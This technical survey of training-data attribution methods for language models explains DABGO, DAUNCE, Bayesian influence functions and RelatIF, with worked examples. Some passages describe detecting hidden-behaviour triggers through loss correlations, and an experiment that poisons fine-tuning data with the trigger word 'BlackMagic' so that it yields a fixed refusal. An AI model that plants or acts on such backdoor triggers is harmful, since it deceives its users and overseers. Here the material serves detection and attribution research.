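| Descent only | 22.5% |
| Ascent only | 83.4% |
| DABGO | 101.2% |

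A probability can't change by more than 100 percentage points, so these must be changes relative to the starting probability. Ascent did much better than descent, unlike in Ko and colleagues' image experiments. This fits the explanation that descent has little gradient to follow when the text is the model's own output. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that generated texts differ in how likely they are under the training data, and that the two directions therefore capture complementary information.

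DABGO may beat ascent alone because it cancels curvature, or because adding the descent lengthens the total path. The ablation doesn't include an ascent of twice the length. Berdoz and colleagues also write the one-directional scores as plain differences, while DABGO takes the absolute value. If they ranked the examples by those plain differences, the ablation removed the absolute value along with the descent. The absolute value could itself have helped DABGO, because the measure of success was also an absolute value. A cleaner test would compare signed scores from one long ascent, two separate paths, and an ascent with its exact reflection.

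### The retraining check

Berdoz and colleagues also tested four generated texts by removing each method's top 20, 50 or 100 training sequences (0.1%, 0.3% or 0.6% of the training set) and retraining the Gutenberg model from scratch. They then measured the new model's loss on the generated text. The loss was consistently higher after removing DABGO's selections than after removing those of BM25, TrackStar or Gecko.

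The retraining result is better evidence than the tail-patch scores, because retraining avoids the circularity that favours loss-change methods on the tail-patch test. It also reflects the sign of the texts' effect, since removing the texts DABGO retrieved would have lowered the loss if they had mostly made the query less likely.

However, the check used only four queries and one small model. It also did not test ascent alone, so it supports DABGO as a whole but does not show that adding descent improves it. The case for using both directions still depends on the Taylor expansion and the tail-patch ablation.

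### Scores for single tokens

A text's loss is an average over its tokens, so DABGO can also show which tokens changed most. For the token at position $t$ of a training example, the score is

$$\sigma_t=\big|\log p_{\theta_{\uparrow}}(z_t\mid z_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_{\downarrow}}(z_t\mid z_{<t})\big|.$$

In the Rome example, the tokens of the shared phrase scored highest. In the passage from Roe's novel, the highest-scoring tokens included several instances of "I", along with "flag", "fires" and "bullets", which fits a first-person account of a battle.

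The token scores don't add up to the score of the text. If one token's loss is 0.5 higher after ascent than after descent, and another's is 0.5 lower, both tokens have a score of 0.5, but they cancel out in the text's score. A text with a low score can therefore be full of highlighted tokens. Berdoz and colleagues also say they haven't established whether the highlighted tokens had any causal role.

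### What the absolute value throws away

The sign of the opposed difference separates texts that support the query from texts that oppose it. Suppose a training page says that the Skye ferry leaves from Glenelg. Training the model away from "Mallaig" may make this page easier to predict, and training towards "Mallaig" may make it harder. The difference might be −0.11. Without the sign, the page would tie with the page of boat times at 0.11, and someone asking why the model answered "Mallaig" would see evidence for a different answer near the top of the list.

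The sign takes no extra computation to keep, and it shows which texts to remove to make the answer less likely. Texts of either sign can still be worth finding, since a developer might want to see everything that bears on an answer.

The absolute value also turns noise into score. Unlike in diffusion models, this noise doesn't come from measuring the loss. It arises because the gradients of two unrelated texts are almost never exactly perpendicular, and their small accidental overlap raises or lowers the loss a little. Suppose these accidental differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their average is zero, but the average of their absolute values is

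$$\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon|=\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80\,\sigma.$$

If we score texts by the absolute difference in loss, unrelated texts get positive scores on average, and those whose losses vary most erratically get the highest scores. Suppose a relevant page has a true difference of 0.05, and an unrelated page's difference is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The unrelated page outranks the relevant one 31% of the time if we keep the sign, and 62% of the time if we take absolute values.

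Keeping the sign only halves the number of unrelated texts that reach a given score by chance, so in a large training set some would still appear near the top. The sign helps more when someone adds up scores, for example to measure how much a whole book contributed. Take an unrelated book with 1,000 passages, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.01. The signed differences mostly cancel, and their sum is typically within about 0.3 of zero. The absolute differences add up to about 8. A relevant book with 100 passages and a true difference of 0.05 in each would total 5, so the unrelated book would score higher just because it is longer. DABGO's users can avoid this by adding up the signed differences over the book before taking any absolute value.

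### A test that may reward the same bias

The absolute tail-patch score has the same weakness. On Gutenberg, training on random examples changed the query's probability by 43% to 54%. One reason may be the length of the generated texts. If the score uses the probability of the whole text, raising the probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.4% raises the text's probability by 49%. One more training step could easily change each token's probability by that 0.4%, even if the examples are unrelated to the query.

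Chang and colleagues kept the sign in their original version of the test and got the opposite order for TrackStar and BM25. When they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of facts, a step on one of TrackStar's top results raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for BM25. Berdoz and colleagues left out the component of TrackStar that adapts it to a particular set of queries, but this probably doesn't explain the reversal, because TrackStar without it still raised the probability by 0.87 points in Chang and colleagues' ablation.

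A more likely reason is that TrackStar divides each gradient by its length, so examples with long gradients get no advantage. A training step on such an example can still change a query's probability a lot. If the probability rises for some queries and falls for others, the average signed change stays near zero, while the average absolute change is large.

The results from Chang and colleagues' larger search, through the model's whole pretraining set, fit this account:

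| Method | Average rise in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient dot product | 0.04 |
| BM25 | 0.83 |
| The same dot product with gradients scaled to equal length | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 2.11 |

Without the scaling, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages. Chang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that scaling improved the signed score, since the test doesn't penalise an example for changing the model's predictions of everything else. They conclude that scaling mainly removes noise.

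The method in the top row is closely related to DABGO. It weights gradients much as the diagonal Fisher matrix does, then multiplies the gradients of the query and the example. A very small DABGO step would measure almost the same product. DABGO could do better because Chang and colleagues sum the loss over all the tokens in a passage, which gives long passages larger gradients than an average would, and because DABGO takes ten steps instead of a tiny one. But the near-zero result in the top row is a reason to want signed tail-patch scores for DABGO as well. The higher loss after retraining suggests that these scores would be positive for at least the four texts in that check.

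### Preparing the opposed fine-tunes in advance

DABGO fine-tunes the model on the query, so none of this work can begin until someone asks about an output. Ma and Nyarko fine-tune for each training example instead, and do it before any query arrives. For an example $z$ they start two copies of the trained model and continue training on the full training set. One copy gives $z$ slightly more weight than usual, and the other gives it slightly less:

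$$\theta^{\pm}_{t+1}=\theta^{\pm}_t-\eta\,\nabla\Big[L(\theta^{\pm}_t)\pm\tfrac{\epsilon}{n}\,\ell(z,\theta^{\pm}_t)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the average training loss. They store both sets of parameters after $T$ steps. When a query arrives, it goes through each stored pair, and the score is

$$s(z,q)=\frac{\ell(q,\theta_z^{+})-\ell(q,\theta_z^{-})}{2\epsilon/n}.$$

A negative score means that extra weight on $z$ makes the query more likely. This method imitates the definition of influence directly and doesn't need the mirrored influence hypothesis. The opposed runs again cancel a second-order term, but here the term comes from the curvature of the query's loss.

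Continuing to train on the whole training set also brings in the Hessian, which Forward-INF leaves out. For small changes, the shift caused by the extra weight on $z$ is $-\frac{\epsilon}{n}S_T\,g_z$, with

$$S_T=\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^t.$$

As $T$ grows, $S_T$ approaches $H^{-1}$, so the score approaches the influence function without requiring a matrix inversion. With a single parameter, a curvature of 4 and a step size of 0.1, $S_T$ is 0.10 after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.23 after five, and it converges to 0.25, the inverse of the curvature. Negative curvature would make $S_T$ grow without limit, so Ma and Nyarko add a damping term.

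On MNIST digits, with a network of 110,000 parameters, the method had a linear datamodeling score of about 0.49, as good as or better than existing methods. Its correlation with the effect of removing single images was only 0.022, but the other methods did no better, and run-to-run noise may hide the effects of single images. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 200 steps and then levelled off. With the largest step size, it fell again in very long runs, probably because the parameters had moved too far for the linear approximation to hold.

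DABGO and Ma and Nyarko's method both need two forward passes for every pair of query and training example. DABGO runs all the training examples through the same two models, while Ma and Nyarko run the query through two different models for each example, so they have to store and reload those models. For the smallest GPT-2, each pair of models takes up about one gigabyte at four bytes per parameter. A training set of 17,000 sequences, about the size of the one in DABGO's retraining check, would need 17 terabytes. At 200 steps per copy, preparing the pairs would take 6.8 million training steps. Training and storing only one copy per example, then reflecting it to get the other, would halve both figures.

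The method needs much less computation and storage if $z$ stands for a large source instead of a single passage. Ma and Nyarko imagine a company that pays publishers according to how much their work contributed to each answer. With fifty publishers, the company would need to store only fifty pairs of models, and it could use them for every later query without computing another gradient.

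## Can random perturbations replace fine-tuning on the query?

DABGO has to fine-tune the model for every query, and Ma and Nyarko's method has to do so for every training example. It is also possible to do neither. Instead, we can make many copies of the model, disturb each one at random, and record every text's loss on every copy. If a training example matters to the query, its loss should rise and fall together with the query's. In the ferry example, four disturbed copies might give these losses:

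| Text | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry sentence (query) | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| Page of boat times | 2.06 | 2.12 | 2.09 | 2.13 |
| Bread recipe | 1.81 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.80 |

The *covariance* measures how much two losses vary together. For each copy, we multiply the two losses' differences from their own averages. We add up these products and divide by the number of copies minus one. The page's covariance with the query is 0.0027, and the recipe's is −0.0002.

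### Why the covariance measures influence

Suppose that each copy's parameters shift by a random amount $\Delta$ with an average of zero. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these shifts records how far the parameters typically move in each direction. To first order, a shift changes the loss on the training example by $g_z^{\top}\Delta$ and the loss on the query by $g_q^{\top}\Delta$, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z,\theta+\Delta),\,\ell(q,\theta+\Delta)\big)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[g_z^{\top}\Delta\,\Delta^{\top}g_q\big]=g_z^{\top}\,\Sigma\,g_q.$$

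Up to a constant, this is the plain gradient dot product if the shifts are equally large in all directions, and the influence function if $\Sigma$ is proportional to $H^{-1}$. In the second case, the shifts are larger in directions where the training loss is flatter, so on average they raise the training loss by the same amount in every direction. As long as the shifts have the right covariance, nobody has to invert the Hessian or compute a gradient for each training example.

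Random shifts in opposite directions are equally likely, so terms combining one text's slope with the other's curvature cancel on average, much as in opposed fine-tunes. But *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) shows that a term containing both texts' curvatures remains, $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H_z\Sigma H_q\Sigma)$. The losses of two fragile texts can therefore move together just because any large shift along a certain direction raises both.

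Suppose the two parameters in our small model shift independently, and the first parameter's shift has a standard deviation of 0.1. The covariance between example A and the query is then $0.5\times1\times0.1^2=0.005$. If the query is as fragile as example C, with a curvature of 20 along the first parameter, its covariance with C is 0.02, even though C's loss has no slope in that direction. If the shifts are a tenth as large, the covariance with the query is 0.00005 for A and 0.000002 for C.

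### Correlation instead of covariance

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of both losses gives their correlation:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(z,q)\approx\frac{g_z^{\top}H^{-1}g_q}{\sqrt{g_z^{\top}H^{-1}g_z}\,\sqrt{g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_q}}.$$

Multiplying an example's gradient by ten multiplies both the top and bottom of this fraction by ten, so the correlation stays the same. The score therefore no longer depends on how sensitive the example is overall.

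With the Hessian that coupled the two parameters, A's loss has a covariance of $\tfrac13$ and a correlation of 1 with the query's loss, while B's has a covariance of −1 and a correlation of −0.33. A's loss changes in proportion to the query's. B's loss varies a lot, but most of that variation is unrelated to the query's loss.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found the same problem in practice. They look for inputs that trigger hidden behaviour by checking whether the loss on each input moves with the losses on trusted inputs. Losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more under perturbation, and this variation can dominate the covariance, so they use correlation by default.

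The drawback is that correlation doesn't predict the size of an effect. The influence function assigns ten times the influence to an example whose gradient is ten times as long, but the example's correlation is no higher.

### DAUNCE

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, produce the random shifts by fine-tuning:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data.
2. Draw a random number $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example $x_i$ in the subset.
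3. Fine-tune a copy of the model, starting from its trained parameters $\theta_0$, to minimise the average of $\ell(x_i,\theta)-2\xi_i\nabla\ell(x_i,\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0)$.
4. Repeat this $K$ times, then compute the covariance or correlation of the losses across the $K$ models.

Near $\theta_0$, the subtracted term turns each example's usual pull on the parameters into a random one. Examples with $\xi_i$ below 0.5 pull as in ordinary training, and the others push the opposite way. The curvature of the loss resists these pushes. Ignoring the choice of subset, the parameters settle at

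$$\Delta=H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2\xi_i-1)\,g_i.$$

The numbers $2\xi_i-1$ are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so their variance is $\tfrac13$. The covariance of the shifts is therefore $\frac{1}{3n}H^{-1}\hat F H^{-1}$, where $\hat F$ is the empirical Fisher matrix. If $\hat F$ equals $H$, this simplifies to $\frac{1}{3n}H^{-1}$, which is the $H^{-1}$ in the influence function up to a constant factor. Pan and colleagues treat the two matrices as equal in their proof, so it relies on the same questionable measure of curvature as several earlier methods.

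The derivation also assumes that each copy trains until the pushes and the curvature balance, but in the language-model experiments each copy trained for just 30 steps. After a very short run, the curvature has had little effect, and the covariance of the shifts is roughly proportional to $\hat F$. Suppose $\hat F=H$ and two directions have curvatures of 1 and 100. At balance, the direction with curvature 100 should get a hundredth of the other's weight, but after a few tiny steps it gets a hundred times as much. Whether 30 steps are enough has to be tested by experiment.

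### Tests of DAUNCE

On CIFAR-10 images, with 200 perturbed models, DAUNCE had a linear datamodeling score of 0.130 using correlation and 0.124 using covariance. A version based on the empirical Fisher matrix scored 0.126 with both. These scores were consistently higher than those of TRAK and LoGra, two methods that compress gradients, and comparable to those of EK-FAC.

DAUNCE seems to need only a modest number of models. Pan and colleagues fitted a curve to its score as $K$ grew, and the curve reaches half its plateau value at about 8 models and 99% at about 54. More models would keep reducing the sampling noise, so the plateau suggests that something else limits the score, such as the approximations in the derivation.

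For larger models, they fine-tuned only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, and made 100 perturbed models for each task. For the mathematics task, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 worked problems. They added up each training example's scores over 2,000 test problems that the model could solve, removed the 500 to 3,000 highest-scoring examples, and fine-tuned again. The model then failed more of the test problems than it did when they instead removed the examples selected using LoGra.

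The other task was instruction following, with Llama-3.1-8B. DAUNCE did slightly worse than LoGra when 5,000 of the 20,000 examples were removed, but better at larger removals, up to 17,500. The mathematics result is more relevant here because finding the few most important examples is a different problem from choosing most of a dataset to discard.

### Attribution on OpenAI's models

Step 3 requires gradients, but OpenAI doesn't give its customers access to them. Pan and colleagues therefore leave out the subtracted term and fine-tune normally on each random subset. The random choice of examples still changes the parameters randomly, and the covariance of these changes again has the form $H^{-1}\hat FH^{-1}$ if training converges. On CIFAR-10, this simpler version scored only slightly lower.

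They tested the method on GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 of which contained the word "BlackMagic" and had the same fixed refusal as the answer. They then made 50 perturbed versions from random sets of 512 examples and calculated the losses from the token probabilities returned by OpenAI's service. They also tried a stricter setting without fine-tuning, in which they perturbed the model by optimising a 50-token prompt on each random set.

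When a query triggered the refusal, the top-ranked examples consistently included poisoned ones in the cases shown. So losses alone can be enough for attribution on a proprietary model. But the poisoned examples shared an unusual word and an identical answer, so a keyword search would have found them too. The method also needs the training texts, so customers can apply it to their own fine-tuning data but not to OpenAI's undisclosed pretraining data.

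### Sampling parameters near the trained model

The *Bayesian influence function*, which Kreer and colleagues adapted to individual trained networks, starts from a probability distribution over models. Parameters with a low training loss are more likely than parameters with a high one. If training example $i$ has weight $\beta_i$, the probability of parameters $w$ is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i\beta_i\ell(x_i,w))$. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which the query's average loss changes as $z$'s weight increases. Differentiating the exponential produces a factor of $-\ell(z,w)$, and differentiating the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one produces a second term:

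$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta_z}\mathbb{E}[\ell(q,w)]=-\mathbb{E}[\ell(z,w)\,\ell(q,w)]+\mathbb{E}[\ell(z,w)]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(q,w)]=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z,w),\ell(q,w)\big).$$

The covariance is therefore exact here, even if the shifts are large or the Hessian isn't invertible. But it describes a change in the average of many models, so it predicts the effect of retraining only if ordinary training produces models with roughly this distribution.

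Kreer and colleagues add a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-\theta\rVert^2$ to stay close to one trained model. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve around $\theta$, its covariance matrix is $(nH+\gamma I)^{-1}$, which gives the influence function with a damping term. They draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the parameters down the loss gradient on a random training batch, pulls them back towards $\theta$ and adds random noise. They then run all the training examples and queries through the model and record their losses.

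In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) measured the same covariance on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each. The covariance was close to zero between addition and division problems, and much larger between problems of the same type. It can therefore separate unrelated skills, at least when they share no vocabulary.

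In retraining tests on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian influence function matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, but EK-FAC was about five times as fast on this small network. Repeating the whole experiment with new random seeds changed the scores substantially, although the methods still agreed with each other within each seed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the linear datamodeling score is unreliable or influence functions miss part of the real effect of training examples.

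The Bayesian influence function did less well in the one retraining test on a language model, for which Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 4,096 Wikipedia sequences and retrained it on 100 random halves of them. It scored 0.110 even after a wide search for good settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain gradient dot product. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap.

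On the largest Pythia models they timed, their method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC, which needs a slow approximation of the Hessian before it can score anything. That comparison used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, and it measured only time and memory. The losses also give a score for every pair of tokens with no extra computation. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, "She" correlated strongly with its French translation "elle", and "3" with "three".

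The two methods sometimes disagreed about whether an example helps or harms. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian influence function scored oranges as helpful and EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suspect that both are right at different scales, because an orange could help the model recognise fruit in general but make it worse at telling lemons from oranges. If so, the result depends on how far the sampler moves the parameters, and the correct distance isn't obvious.

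### When only the final model is available

Random perturbations of the finished model also don't show how an example's influence changed during training, and that influence can change sign. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), Lee, Smith and colleagues followed a small network as it learned the properties of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning once the network began separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" showed the same reversal.

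Many people have only the final model, for instance because they downloaded it. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that these users should measure how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, since they can't measure what the example contributed during training.

Their reference for sensitivity is *further training*. Starting from the final model, they continue training once on the full dataset and once without example $z$, and compare the query's loss. The score is the average difference over random orders of the data, $\xi$:

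$$a(z,q)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(q,\theta^{\,\text{further}}_{-z,\xi})-\ell(q,\theta^{\,\text{further}}_{\xi})\big].$$

Subtracting the second loss removes the changes that would happen anyway because the model had not converged. In the main experiments, Wei and colleagues subtracted the average loss over all the leave-one-out runs instead, because this was less noisy.

They compared eight gradient-based methods against further training on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and SST-2, a set of film-review phrases labelled positive or negative. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, with 100 random orders for each. They then measured the cosine similarity between each method's scores and the reference scores.

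The gradient dot product often matched well at first, but the match worsened with further training. Influence functions based on more careful Hessian approximations worsened less, but never matched as well as the dot product at its best. This makes sense because curvature has little effect on the first few steps. All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular datasets. On SST-2, which used the language model BERT, nearly all the reference scores were close to zero, and the same two phrases were the most influential for almost every query.

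Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first 10 to 20 random orders, but the reference still takes a lot of compute. The BERT runs alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours. The reference also measures something quite different from the effect of training without the example. On the two datasets where Wei and colleagues also retrained from scratch, the gradient-based scores had almost no relation to the retraining results, though noise may explain part of this.

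The experiments didn't include loss covariances, which would be a natural addition because increasing $\gamma$ in the Bayesian influence function makes the shifts more equal in all directions, moving the score from an influence function towards a dot product. Testing different values of $\gamma$ with different amounts of further training would show whether one value works well for all of those amounts.

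### Many queries or few

The perturbed models don't depend on the query, so one set serves every query. Take the mathematics experiment, with 20,000 training examples, 2,000 queries and 100 perturbed models. Leaving aside the fine-tuning, the methods would need this many forward passes:

| Method | One query | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-INF | 40,000 | 40 million |
| DABGO | 40,000 | 80 million |
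| DAUNCE | 2 million | 2.2 million |

DAUNCE needs 100 fine-tunes in total, compared with 2,000 for Forward-INF and 4,000 for DABGO. A developer has to store the perturbed models to answer later queries. Storage is easy when each model is a small set of LoRA matrices, but the Bayesian influence function may use thousands of full-sized samples, so it is more practical to collect the queries first and run them while the sampler is working.

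Random perturbations introduce sampling noise into the correlations. For two unrelated texts, the standard error of the correlation across $K$ independent models is about $1/\sqrt K$. With the four copies in the ferry example, the bread recipe has a correlation of −0.28 with the query by chance. With 100 models the standard error is 0.1, and halving it takes 400 models. Among 20,000 unrelated training examples, the highest chance correlation would be about 0.4 with 100 models and 0.2 with 400, so an example with a real but modest correlation could easily rank below many irrelevant ones.

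Samples from Langevin dynamics are noisier still, because each one starts from the previous one. If the sampler in the Pythia-14M test used the plain update, the pull towards the trained parameters removed about 5% of the remaining shift per step. The 1,200 recorded samples would then be equivalent to only about 60 independent ones in flat directions, which may partly explain the low score.

Fine-tuning on the query avoids this noise because it moves the parameters in the direction that matters for that query, while a random shift mostly moves them in irrelevant directions. For a single output, fine-tuning is therefore more precise and takes less compute. Random perturbations become worthwhile when there are at least as many queries as perturbed models.

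## Why do difficult examples and large gradients raise the score?

The correlation between two losses doesn't depend on how sensitive either loss is, but the scores of Forward-INF and DABGO do. After one small ascent step on the query with learning rate $\gamma$, the loss on a training example rises by

$$s(z)\approx\gamma\,g_q\cdot g_z=\gamma\,\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

where $\lVert g\rVert$ is the length, or *norm*, of a gradient and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The step size and the query's norm are the same for every training example, so the ranking depends on the example's norm and the cosine. Of these two, only the cosine has anything to do with the query.

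In the two-parameter example, B outranks A because its gradient has a norm of 5.10 against A's 0.5, although its cosine with the query is only 0.196 against A's 1. A text that has nothing to do with the query can outrank a relevant one in the same way. Say the page of boat times has a gradient norm of 2 and a cosine of 0.20, and a page of garbled text has a norm of 30 and an accidental cosine of 0.02. The garbled page scores higher, at 0.6 against 0.4. Weighting the step by the Fisher matrix changes how we measure lengths and angles, but the score still depends on the length of the example's gradient.

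### How difficulty lengthens the gradient

A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If fine-tuning lowers the correct token's logit by $a$, the loss on that token rises by $a+\ln(1-p+pe^{-a})$, where $p$ is its original probability. The table shows the effect of the same logit changes on an easy, a medium and a difficult token. The opposed difference compares lowering the logit by 1 with raising it by 1.

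| Original probability | Original loss | Rise when the logit falls by 1 | Opposed difference | Rise when the logit falls by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 5.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 9.31 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.99 |

For a small change, the rise in loss is proportional to the slope of the loss, $1-p$. A fall of 1 in the logit therefore raises the loss 58 times as much for the difficult token as for the easy one. Using opposed fine-tunes doesn't remove this difference, because they cancel the curvature of the loss but not its slope. With them, the ratio between the two tokens grows to about 85.

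By the chain rule, an example's gradient with respect to the parameters is the slope of the loss with respect to the logit, multiplied by the gradient of the logit. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, prove that in a model with a single output, a lower loss always means a smaller slope for the usual loss functions. With several outputs there are exceptions. The logit's gradient also varies between examples, so loss doesn't determine the gradient norm exactly, but loss and gradient norm tracked each other closely in the networks Hammoudeh and Lowd trained.

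Mislabelled examples rise in the ranking for this reason. If a classifier is 99% sure that a photograph shows a frog and its label is "aeroplane", the label has a probability of at most 0.01 and the slope of the example's loss is close to 1. Outliers also rise, because little else in the training set helps the model predict them.

Garima and colleagues used this to find wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the training images by self-influence, which is an image's TracIn score with itself as the query. The cosine is then always 1, so the score reduces to $\sum_i\eta_i\lVert g_z\rVert^2$. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. This shows that gradient norms can be used to find wrong labels, but not that TracIn can identify the sources of a particular output.

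The effect also depends on the network's design. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found that the gradient norms of mislabelled images stood out more from those of clean images in networks with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales internal activations.

When difficult examples dominate, different queries often return the same training examples. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used influence functions to find the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 handwritten test digits. Only 2,704 different images ranked first, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.168. In another test, a network guessed the language of surnames and correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most influential training names for that prediction included "Tokovoi" and "Bakai", Russian names that the network had misclassified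 as Japanese.

### Influential examples with almost no gradient

Small gradients cause the opposite error. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". These networks always called a handwritten zero an aeroplane, whereas networks trained without the zeros classified handwritten digits almost at random. The zeros were clearly responsible, yet no standard method consistently placed them among the five most influential training images, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

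The networks learned the zeros easily because they look alike, so the zeros' typical loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the effect on the zeros' scores a *low-loss penalty*. The low scores are partly right, because the networks could learn the same thing from the other 149 zeros if one were removed, as with the forty pages that name Mallaig. But they are misleading for anyone who wants to find the whole group.

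The score fails more clearly on a single memorised page. Suppose only one page connects Skye with Mallaig, and the model predicts the name on that page with probability 0.9999. Retraining without the page would probably change the model's answer, but the slope of the page's loss on that token is only 0.0001. An exact influence function could compensate, because the curvature of the loss, $p(1-p)$, shrinks along with the slope. In practice, the damping term stops the curvature from getting that small, and a plain ascent step doesn't use the curvature.

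Longer unlearning should reduce this penalty. In the table's last column, where the logit falls by 10, the difficult token's loss rises by less than twice as much as the easy token's. However, longer unlearning also moves fragile examples up the ranking.

Another option is to measure gradients before the model has fitted the example. On a digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found that scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched their step-by-step estimates better than scores from the last checkpoint, where the gradients are small. Methods that fine-tune only the finished model start from that last checkpoint, where this problem is worst.

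### Discounting the norm

The simplest remedy is to divide by the example's gradient norm. The opposed differences for A and B were 0.10 and 0.20. Division gives 0.2 for A and 0.039 for B, so A now ranks first. Dividing by the query's norm and the total step length as well gives the *cosine similarity*,

$$\cos(g_q,g_z)=\frac{g_q\cdot g_z}{\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert},$$

which is 1 for A and 0.196 for B. Many gradient-based methods now use it. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small network to predict influence rankings, adopts it to avoid giving too much weight to examples with large gradients. According to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), LESS, a method for selecting instruction data, uses it to keep long answers from dominating.

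Using $\lVert g_z\rVert$ is difficult for a loss-change method because computing it normally requires the backward pass that Ko and colleagues designed Forward-INF to avoid. However, it is only one number per example, and a developer can compute it once and reuse it for every query. Random perturbations can also estimate it from losses alone. If the parameters shift by random amounts with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the loss on $z$ has a standard deviation of about $\sigma\lVert g_z\rVert$. With 50 perturbed copies of the model, the estimate would typically be within about 10% of the true value.

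*Relative influence*, or RelatIF, starts from the influence function. Barshan and colleagues ask which example could change the query's loss the most if each one were allowed to move the parameters by only a fixed distance $\delta$. Giving $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by $\epsilon\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert$, so the largest weight allowed is $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert$. Multiplying this by the influence, and dropping $\delta$, gives

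$$\frac{\lvert g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z\rvert}{\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert}.$$

With the Hessian that coupled the two parameters, A had an influence of $\tfrac13$ and B had an influence of −1, so B had the larger effect. Relative influence reverses the order, with 0.89 for A and 0.32 for B.

A second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead of its parameters:

$$\frac{\lvert g_q^{\top}F^{-1}g_z\rvert}{\sqrt{g_z^{\top}F^{-1}g_z}}.$$

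If $F$ equals $H$, this gives the same ranking of examples as the absolute value of the loss correlation from random perturbations, because the two differ only by a factor that depends on the query.

On the handwritten digits, the first version of RelatIF chose 8,582 different top images for the 10,000 queries, with an average probability of 0.929. For the query "Vasyukov", it returned names such as Gasyukov and Tzayukov. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that heavy damping makes RelatIF rank examples much as cosine similarity does, because the damping term outweighs the Hessian and cancels from the fraction, leaving $g_q\cdot g_z/\lVert g_z\rVert$.

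Hammoudeh and Lowd apply the same idea to TracIn. Their *gradient aggregated similarity*, or GAS, replaces both gradients with vectors of length 1 at every checkpoint:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(q,\theta_i)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(z,\theta_i)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(q,\theta_i)\rVert}.$$

The query's norm also matters here, because it differs between checkpoints. It tends to be large early in training, when the parameters are still partly random, so without normalisation one early checkpoint could dominate the sum. In the frog and aeroplane experiment, the top five examples were consistently handwritten zeros, both for GAS and for the normalised versions of the other methods.

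A few layers can still dominate a gradient norm taken over the whole network. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that in some of their networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half of the query's gradient norm. They therefore also tried normalising each layer separately, which usually worked even better in tests where they removed the top-ranked images and retrained.

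Dividing by the original loss needs no gradients, but it overcorrects. When the logit falls by 1, the ratio of the rise to the original loss is 1.70 for the easy token, 0.89 for the medium one and 0.22 for the difficult one. The easy token now ranks first, although all three logits changed equally. In MUCS, Serrà and colleagues use a score that divides by the sum of the losses before and after unlearning. This also favours the easy token, but less strongly, with values of 0.45, 0.31 and 0.10.

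### Is the gradient norm a confound?

A training step moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient, so an example with a large gradient changes the model more. Hammoudeh and Lowd agree, and object only that standard methods depend so heavily on the gradient's norm that they miss influential examples with small gradients. If influence means the effect of removing an example, cosine similarity discards some of it by ignoring the gradient's norm.

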